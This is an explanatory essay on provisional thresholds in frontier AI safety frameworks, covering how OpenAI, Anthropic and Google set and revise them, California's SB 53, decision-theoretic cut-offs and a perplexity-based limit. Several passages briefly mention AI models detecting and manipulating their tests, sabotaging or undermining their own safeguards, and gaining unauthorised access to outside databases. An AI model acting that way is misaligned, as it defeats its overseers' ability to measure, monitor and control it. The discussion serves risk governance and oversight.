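# Provisional Thresholds in AI Safety Frameworks: How They Are Chosen, Audited, Replicated and Revised

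## What a safety threshold is and why it is marked provisional

An AI safety threshold is a point, set in advance, above which a developer or government must take a specified action, such as adding safeguards, filing a report, withholding a release or stopping work on a model. These thresholds apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They let companies and lawmakers reserve the strictest precautions for the few models that may need them.

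Company thresholds date from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers publish protocols for managing severe risks. The first protocol appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to writing one. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve protocols, nine of which contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Lawmakers have set thresholds too, notably in the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53).

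Most of the people who set these thresholds had little evidence for where to set them, and many have said so. A provisional threshold is one that its makers adopt now but say they may change as evidence arrives.

### The parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study commissioned by the state's governor, treats a threshold as a simple decision rule in which anyone who exceeds a set value for some quantity receives more scrutiny. Such rules are common in other fields. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, a children's product may contain no more than 100 parts of lead per million, and the European Union puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

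On this account, a threshold consists of a thing to measure, a level and a response. An AI threshold also needs somebody to decide whether a given model has reached the level, because no instrument measures how much a model would help a terrorist. Two accountants reading a bank's assets off its balance sheet, by contrast, will mostly agree.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes all four parts in its treatment of cybersecurity. The capability to be measured is a model's ability to help develop hacking tools and carry out attacks or defences. OpenAI sets two levels. A model is at "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is at "Critical" if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help,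 or if it can devise and execute a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse and security controls to protect the model. Large-scale use inside the company requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and controls that would be good enough. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

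Neither level is defined by a number, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which targets count as "hardened". The fourth part therefore matters more here than it would in banking. OpenAI runs automated tests with fixed pass marks, but it describes the decision as a holistic judgement in which test scores are one input.

### Compute, capability, risk and red lines

Thresholds differ most in what they measure. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defined the main types for its 166 expert respondents, and those definitions are now a convenient standard.

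A compute threshold is a set number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers use the figure as a stand-in for what a model can do and how much damage it might cause.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce human experts whose absence now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic imagines a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a well-resourced team, with perhaps millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-class specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.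 These details make the threshold much clearer than "dangerous biological knowledge" would be, though applying it still takes a good deal of judgement.

(Usage varies a little. Schuett and colleagues build adequate safeguards into their definition of a capability threshold, while noting that other people treat safeguards as the response to crossing one. The second reading is simpler and matches the way OpenAI and Anthropic set out their tables.)

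A risk threshold states both the probability and the severity of a harm, because multiplying them into one number loses information. A yearly chance of one in a million of killing 10,000 people and a yearly chance of one in a hundred of killing one person both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, yet few governments would treat them alike. Complete risk thresholds are hard to find in company frameworks. Among the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nearest is a level that Google DeepMind set in 2025 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This definition describes a risk but contains no figure. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions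 of dollars of damage, but it attaches no probability.

A strict red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though Schuett and colleagues warn that the term "red line" has no agreed definition. Company rules that resemble red lines tend to be conditional. Under its framework, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger. OpenAI's halt at Critical is similar. Both companies may resume work once they have good enough safeguards.

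The types also differ in how early they can be applied. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists, and the effects on society appear later still. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats this timing as a main consideration in choosing a threshold, along with how well people agree on the measurement and whether outsiders can check it. The closer a quantity is to actual harm, the later and less reliably it can be known, so anyone who wants an early threshold must use a proxy that will need correcting.

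### What "provisional" can describe

When a company calls a threshold provisional, it may mean that the level could move, that the test for it could change, or that the company has not reached a conclusion about a particular model. People conflate these meanings, which is a mistake because they call for different degrees of suspicion.

The level at which a threshold is set can change. Anthropic has a threshold for the automation of AI research, meant to catch the point when AI begins to speed up its own development dramatically. In July 2026 the company revised it, remarking that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Discussion had raised the case of AI progress that runs at a steady pace but would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic decided that a model in this case has not crossed the threshold, since a steady trend may simply continue. The revision settled what counts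 as crossing the threshold, regardless of any one model's test results.

The indicator is the test or measurement that stands in for the capability. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. After a high score, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or probing by human experts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds" that a model should trigger before it reaches one of the company's critical capability levels. Google may change an alert threshold without changing the critical level. It may do so if progress is so fast that the safety margin has become too thin, or if a model has already triggered the threshold but Google's experts conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

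A determination is a decision about whether one model meets a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. Although its evaluations were only a few days old and still preliminary, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further evidence showed Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. The August announcement used the definition of Critical that OpenAI had published in 2025, and the change over the next three and a half weeks was in OpenAI's confidence that Astra met it.

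That is a respectable way for a determination to be provisional, because OpenAI took precautions before it was certain. The case also shows that Critical was not a strict red line, since OpenAI went on to prepare Astra for release with stronger safeguards. OpenAI could also have used the word "provisional" if it had responded to the August results by redefining Critical so that Astra fell below it, which would have been much worse.

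### Why thresholds carry the label

The most basic reason thresholds are provisional is that nobody has measured how much harm a given capability leads to. Regulators of cars or medicines can count injuries, but OpenAI has no such record because it tracks a capability only if the resulting harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that safeguards may be necessary against harms "that have never been realized". In place of an accident record, it uses a threat model, which is a reasoned account of how a capability could lead to catastrophe, and experts can disagree about such accounts.

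Other companies add similar caveats. Google bases its framework on "early and evolving research" and expects its assessments often to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Microsoft, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says it prefers qualitative thresholds at a time of "nascent and evolving understanding". The coding company Magic calls its capability levels "illustrative". Anthropic dropped an early trigger for autonomous capabilities, which it described in retrospect as an attempt to have some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats.

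Even if the link to harm were known, the tests would go out of date. A result can become wrong even when the model hasn't changed, because testers get better at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. Outsiders get better at it too, as they find new prompts and write new software to connect the model to tools. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. The usual remedy is a safety margin, which means acting well before a model reaches the threshold to allow for what the tests have missed. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer. The company replaced it with more general requirements in 2024 because, it said, the science of evaluations was not mature enough to confidently predict the precise buffer needed.

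Anthropic goes further in its current policy, writing that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether thresholds have been passed, or on which safeguards will then be necessary. In effect, it has published a table of thresholds without specifying how to tell when they have been reached. Instead of a fixed test, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the relevant catastrophe will not become significantly more likely. Such an argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

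Compute thresholds avoid the problem of elicitation, but they still become outdated, because more efficient training methods let developers build more capable models with fewer operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, raised this concern about SB 53 soon after the law passed, and added that models below the threshold already carried some risk. It cited the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which the threshold would not have covered, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

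Thresholds are also provisional because safeguards and attackers change. Whether a capability is dangerous enough to require a response depends partly on existing defences and on who is trying to get round them. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard against the misuse of models for known chemical and biological weapons, but will not guarantee it in a landscape with "continually adaptive attackers". It also gives no guarantee for the risk that a model might itself commit sabotage, because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests. Google notes that it cannot always anticipate the right protections for models beyond the current frontier, so it may wait until a model reaches the threshold and choose them based on the threats at that time.

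The last reason thresholds are provisional is that society has not agreed how much risk from AI it will tolerate, and better testing would not settle that. Google's framework requires the company to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and OpenAI's calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it. For now, the companies themselves decide what is acceptable. The experts in the Schuett survey generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. They also agreed that thresholds should be justified, but reached no consensus on how. The options included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, public preferences and the limits used in other industries.

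These results warrant some caution. Schuett and colleagues collected them in the autumn of 2024, fewer than half of the 379 people they invited took part, and they did not directly ask whether thresholds were the right tool, though some respondents volunteered doubts. Still, if specialists could not agree on what would justify a threshold, a company can hardly claim that its own rests on a settled public standard. More research can narrow the other uncertainties, but someone with the authority to do so must decide how much risk is tolerable, and until then any threshold that depends on that decision is provisional.

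### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence as an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may entrench a policy that does not work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The danger of waiting had become more concrete by the time the report was written, in November 2026. It notes that in the year since SB 53 passed, models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

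A provisional threshold seems like a natural solution because it lets policymakers act now on the understanding that the rule will change. SB 53 follows a version of this strategy. The law uses a compute threshold to help identify the developers it covers. It requires the largest of them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous. Government bodies then have powers to verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues think the main value of this approach is the evidence it should produce for better rules later.

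The weakness of this strategy is that a rule labelled provisional may never be revised. Singer and colleagues partly concede this. They argue that early choices, such as which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape California's management of AI risk "for years to come". If so, calling an early rule provisional helps prevent entrenchment only if somebody gathers the evidence and somebody has the power and incentive to act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already warned of "ossification" in 2025, and it recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as periodically adjust the number. This is sound advice, because a new figure for training compute will not help much if training compute has stopped tracking danger.

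### When the label is an excuse

Less charitably, a company may call a threshold "provisional" to keep it vague and avoid binding itself. If a developer has named neither the test for a threshold nor the response to crossing it, no outsider can show that it broke its promise.

The complaint has some basis. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities and had given no details of its capability tests. The first gap is more serious, because a company that promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards can end the halt by specifying some and calling them adequate. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, *OpenAI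 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The response had some substance, since the new monitoring alone added about 20 per cent in computing overhead. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules with a particular model in hand and a release in view, when a company has most reason to find its own safeguards sufficient. The experts in the Schuett survey thought conflicts of interest could influence both the setting and the evaluation of thresholds, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below the thresholds.

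The companies have a reasonable defense of vague thresholds. When Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that such tests can miss new risks and can also be stricter than the real danger warrants. It later called fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid" for similar reasons. A precise test of the wrong thing is no better than admitting ignorance, and it may be worse, since people will believe the result. Vagueness alone therefore does not prove bad faith. But a company that cannot yet be specific and one that does not want to be will publish much the same sentences, so outsiders cannot easily tell them apart.

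A provisional threshold should at least come with an explanation of what is unknown and what kind of evidence would settle it. "We will update this as we learn more" specifies neither. Anthropic's note on its automated-research threshold is better because it describes the case that caused the difficulty and how the company resolved it, which gives critics something specific to disagree with.

The threshold also needs an owner, a named person or body with the duty to keep it under review, and a procedure for changing it that sets out who proposes a revision, who approves it, and where the public can see what changed. If a threshold has no owner, nobody is accountable when it becomes outdated. Even an owner who knows that a threshold is wrong may be unable to correct it without a procedure, or may correct it without public notice. Anthropic's policy has both an owner and a procedure. The chief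 executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

That is a real procedure, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may propose changing a threshold, also have the last word on whether a risk assessment is adequate for Anthropic to go ahead with a model. The board's approval is the main check on the changes they propose. In California, the compute threshold will be reviewed by a body that has no frontier model to sell. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions that determine SB 53's coverage need updating, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. The department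 can recommend a new threshold but cannot enact one.

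## How capability thresholds are derived from tolerable risk

The most defensible way to set a capability threshold is to start with how much harm society will tolerate and work down to a test score. Somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable, describe how a model could cause it, work out what abilities the model would need, choose a test for those abilities, and pick the score that triggers action. Companies publish something about most of these steps, but rarely enough for an outsider to follow the whole reasoning.

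*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2024) argues for starting with risk. A risk threshold states outright how much risk is too much, so later decisions can be judged against it. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from a given model. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. Similarly, bridge design codes take account of tolerable failure rates, while site inspectors check the thickness of the steel.

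### From harm to test score

How much harm to tolerate is a judgement about values that experiments cannot settle. Surveys can record what people say they would accept, and regulators can look up what they let other industries impose, but choosing between these guides still requires that judgement. Companies have so far said more about severity than about probability. Anthropic, for instance, uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its policy also requires the company to explain in periodic Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Under this approach, more risk is tolerable when the models are more useful, and Anthropic estimates both the usefulness and the tolerable risk.

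Suppose a country accepts, from AI models, an added chance of one in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The threat model turns this allowance into a limit on how much help an AI model may give. Suppose also that an attacker must get through three stages (design, production and release) and has a 1 per cent chance at each, so that one attempt in a million succeeds. An AI model that raises the chance at the production stage to 10 per cent, and changes nothing else, raises the overall chance of success to one in 100,000, an increase of nine in a million per attempt. If ten groups try each year, the added risk is 9 in 100,000, just inside the allowance, but if twenty try, it is 18 in 100,000, nearly double the allowance.

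Trials with volunteers can provide some evidence about the production stage. To estimate the number of attempts, an analyst can use police records and history, but these predate the model, and people who would never have tried before may do so with a more helpful model. The stages are also not independent, since a group that is good at one is probably good at the others. Whether a model is acceptable can therefore depend on a number that somebody has to guess.

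Most companies do this reasoning in words. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them. A model below the level lacks something that path requires, so Google can treat its risk as acceptable without estimating any probabilities. Reaching the level does not make the harm likely, so a model above it may still be harmless. This reasoning covers only the paths Google identified, and deciding which paths are foreseeable is again a judgement.

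OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal route to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability criterion can exclude a serious danger simply because nobody has a test for it. OpenAI deals with this problem by keeping a second list of "research categories", which include nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards. These categories have suggested responses but no High or Critical levels. The thresholds therefore cover the dangers that OpenAI thinks it can measure, which are not necessarily the largest.

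The next step is to describe the capability, and small differences in wording can move the threshold considerably. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of usable flaws. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that a model might make human hackers vastly more productive well before it automated anything, so the harm could arrive while the model was still below High. The objection is a good one, and it comes from a difference in threat models, since "automate" describes AI that replaces hackers and leaves out AI that assists them.

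Evidence is strongest at the indicator, because testers can run an experiment. In a human uplift study, for example, they give one group of novices a model and another group only ordinary tools, and compare how each group does at a laboratory task. They have to rely on judgement again when they infer from the results whether the model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI makes a larger inference of this kind when it uses biological tests as the indicator for its whole biological and chemical category, on the grounds that biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a reason to test biology first, but it gives little reason to think that a model's score in biology shows what it can do in chemistry.

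For research on AI itself, the indicator can be much closer to the danger. Google notes that outsiders may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's ability to help with weapons, but it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does. Google can therefore check whether its own research has sped up.

The last step, the cut-off score, needs a link between scores and danger. Suppose experts believe that a model scoring 40 on some test has a 1 per cent chance of giving an attacker the help described above, and a model scoring 70 has a 10 per cent chance. These beliefs do not fix the cut-off. The developer must also decide whether 1 per cent is enough to act on. (Errors in the score itself, and the safety margins that allow for them, complicate matters further.)

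### When a small probability is enough

Elementary decision theory has a rule for acting under this sort of uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. A developer that adds safeguards to a harmless model pays the cost of a false alarm, *F*, in delay, lost revenue and benefits that users go without. A developer that leaves a dangerous model alone pays the cost of a miss, *M*. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

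*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 99, the right-hand side is 1/100, so the developer should act once the probability of danger passes 1 per cent. At exactly 1 per cent, acting and not acting have the same expected loss, since 0.99 × 1 and 0.01 × 99 both equal 0.99. In the example above, the cut-off score would be 40.

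Only the ratio of the two harms affects the probability at which someone should act, so doubling both changes nothing. If a false alarm is rated at 1, someone who rates a miss at 999 should act at 0.1 per cent, and someone who rates it at 9 should wait for 10 per cent. Two people may also both read the test correctly and agree on 99 for a miss, but disagree about the false alarm. If one of them rates it at 10, perhaps because delaying a model delays medical research, she should act at 10/109, or about 9 per cent, and the cut-off score moves from 40 to nearly 70.

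The rule assumes that safeguards work. To drop this assumption, let safeguards cost *C* whether or not they turn out to be necessary, let an unguarded dangerous model cause a loss *L*, and let safeguards prevent a share *s* of that loss. Acting is then worthwhile when *p* > *C* / (*sL*). With *C* at 1, *L* at 100 and perfect safeguards, the threshold is again 1 per cent. (The first version used the net cost of a miss, which is 100 less the 1 saved on safeguards.) If the safeguards prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. Poor safeguards raise the threshold for using them because they prevent less loss at the same cost, so the developer should work out the cost of a stronger measure, such as withholding the model.

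It is harder to decide whose costs go into the formula. A company bears most of the cost of a false alarm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs society 99, but the company expects to bear only 9 of that through lawsuits and lost customers. The formula then gives 10 per cent using the company's costs and 1 per cent using society's. This difference can arise without anyone at the company being dishonest, and it is the best argument for letting someone else choose the numbers, or at least for making the company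 publish them.

The harm from a miss also depends on whether the developer can undo it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treated biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that customers reach only through a company's servers, because the company can withdraw such a model and small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before anything large happens. This argument is reasonable for a gradual rise in petty hacking. It is weaker for a pathogen, where the first noticeable misuse might be the catastrophe, and it does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

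The companies do make this kind of trade-off, though without figures. The clearest example is Google's reasoning about the security it recommends at each level. At its cyber level, Google thinks stricter security is probably not worth the lost innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation would soften the effects of a stolen model. At the level where a model could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends "exceptional security" despite that loss, because a thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities. Google uses these judgements about *F* and *M* to choose how strong the response should be, but does not say what probability of danger would trigger it.

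### Three companies on one danger

Biological and chemical weapons are the best case for comparing thresholds because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all worry about much the same attacker. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, but in May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Google's wording dates from April 2026 and Anthropic's from July.

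| Level | Who receives the help | Compared with | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creation of known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory equipment | No baseline stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or the complete production of a regulated or new biological one |
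| Google, Tracked | Attackers with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | A material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, Critical | Attackers with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | No baseline stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
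| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Design and deployment of weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |

OpenAI's High threshold, Google's Critical threshold and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons all concern amateurs, but a model can cross one without crossing the others. A model that helps a novice make a known toxin but not spread it seems to cross OpenAI's threshold, which requires only that the novice can create the threat. It probably doesn't cross Anthropic's, which also requires help with deployment. Whether it crosses Google's depends on how many people would try and how many would succeed, because Google's wording refers to expected harm and so involves the whole calculation from the invented example.

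Google's definition is the closest to a risk threshold and therefore the most principled of the three, but also the hardest to test. OpenAI's is easier to test, but a model can cross it while adding little to the danger, because hardly anybody wants to use the model that way. Koessler et al. would presumably want both a calculation like Google's to derive the threshold and a rule like OpenAI's for daily use.

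OpenAI compares each new model with a fixed 2021 baseline, which prevents risk from building up through a series of models that each look harmless beside the last. Google also compares a model with a world that lacks generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's own release adds less risk. This reasoning is sound for one company at one moment, but if every company uses it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

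OpenAI places High where a model significantly increases an existing kind of risk, which for this category means more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents. It places Critical where a model creates a risk with no ready precedent, such as a new pathogen as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones, which could kill millions and leave society with few defences. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. The Tracked level, which it added in 2026, covers significant harm that could come from less capable models. Anthropic bases its threshold for new weapons on the shortage of human experts, which limits their development.

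These reasons explain the order of the levels but not where each one is set. OpenAI does not say how many more attacks would count as a significant increase, and Google does not put a number on "severe scale". Anthropic's argument comes closest to justifying a specific threshold, because it makes a factual claim that biologists could dispute. If the real barrier turned out to be laboratory skill or access to materials, Anthropic would have a reason to move the threshold.

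The companies are more willing to give numbers for the automation of AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, relative to both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. In its example, if ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress in one. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Google requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and adds a higher level for a model that can automate any of its AI research teams at roughly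 comparable cost.

On speed alone, Anthropic's threshold would be reached at about twice the normal pace and OpenAI's at five times. The baselines differ, and OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that is a superhuman research scientist, which might appear before the fivefold speedup. But such a large gap between two leading companies suggests that neither number follows from evidence about where the danger starts. Companies can put numbers on these thresholds because they can measure their own research, whereas they have no way to count would-be poisoners.

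### The expert survey

If evidence cannot settle where a threshold should lie, the question is who should decide and on what grounds. The largest attempt to find out what specialists think is a survey that Schuett and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD published in August 2025.

The organisers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts, who come from government, business, universities and civil society, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The response rate was 43.8 per cent, even after the organisers extended the deadline three times. Participants saw definitions of the main terms and then rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They could also answer "I don't know", skip any question, or explain their reasons. Alongside the survey, the organisers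 ran a public consultation to pick up views the experts might have missed.

The participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They wanted different types of threshold for different purposes, some to trigger closer scrutiny and others to trigger extra safeguards or a pause. Most thought that when a model crosses a threshold, the company should announce it publicly and inform key stakeholders. They did not agree as widely on what else the company should do.

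The people surveyed reached no consensus on how to justify capability thresholds, for which the survey offered three grounds: threat models, human uplift studies and risk thresholds. A committee of these people would probably agree on its membership much faster than on its first number.

The survey is a useful record of opinion among people who follow the subject, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 166 participants. Only 116 finished, or 31 per cent of those invited. About 160 people answered the opening question on what qualities a threshold should have, and about 130 answered the one on justification. Those who finished may well be the people who think thresholds are worth arguing about. The questionnaire also took its definitions of a threshold and a risk threshold from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett co-wrote, and the organisers asked people who had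 worked on that paper for suggestions. This was a sensible way to write a clear questionnaire, but it means that agreement with the paper's general scheme of different thresholds for different jobs is not quite an independent finding.

### Perplexity as an alternative metric

All of this assumes that somebody can foresee the harm. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that does not require such foresight. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and build shared safety standards on it. A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the broader idea and called on AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems and to have safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how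 much smarter than people AI can get*).

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To find its perplexity, researchers take text the model has not seen and average the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. A lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent.

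Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about one half. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a long passage in which he admits that he does not know what these capabilities will be and that OpenAI might not be testing for them. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

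Pachocki reverses the usual derivation by starting with a measurement, and the safeguard he asks for is a general ability to see what a model is doing, whatever the threat. A serious argument for this approach is that a capability threshold protects only against dangers someone has listed, and language models have often shown abilities that nobody had listed. Perplexity also avoids some of the difficulty of elicitation, because measuring it does not depend on finding the prompt that brings out a model's best work. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling perplexity a natural metric for limits on the pace of AI.

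Perplexity's great weakness is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train the model further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers, which accounts for much of its usefulness. Mowshowitz observed that, in OpenAI's own data, pretraining scores had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Anyone who had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have missed nearly all of that progress.

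Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but thought it a poor basis for a limit by itself because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would, for example, treat two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals. The Rupture Brief reported that his figures showed them with nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

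Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is worse than an ordinary loophole, because the cap would shift effort into a stage of training that it does not measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would escape such a cap. He compared open-weight reasoning models of equal perplexity released at different times, and found that their capabilities improved 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). On that estimate, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate might also be too low under a cap, because companies would put all their effort into the methods still allowed.

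Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss on each token. Suppose one model divides a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.76, for a total of 760. A second model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 1,500 tokens has an average loss of only 0.51, and would appear to be well past Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but each company also tests on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Outsiders cannot rerun either company's test. The Rupture Brief noted that neither of OpenAI's essays provided for outside checks, while Kaplan's reply raised the use of evaluators inside the companies.

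The deeper problem is that the limit, a loss of 0.70, corresponds to no particular harm. Pachocki reached the figure by extrapolating from recent progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quoted, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. If that is right, a company can use perplexity to recognize when a model goes beyond what it has experience with, which is a good reason to stop and run more tests. To judge whether the model is safe to use, somebody still has to work out what it could do and how much harm would follow.

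## Training-compute thresholds in law and the powers to amend them

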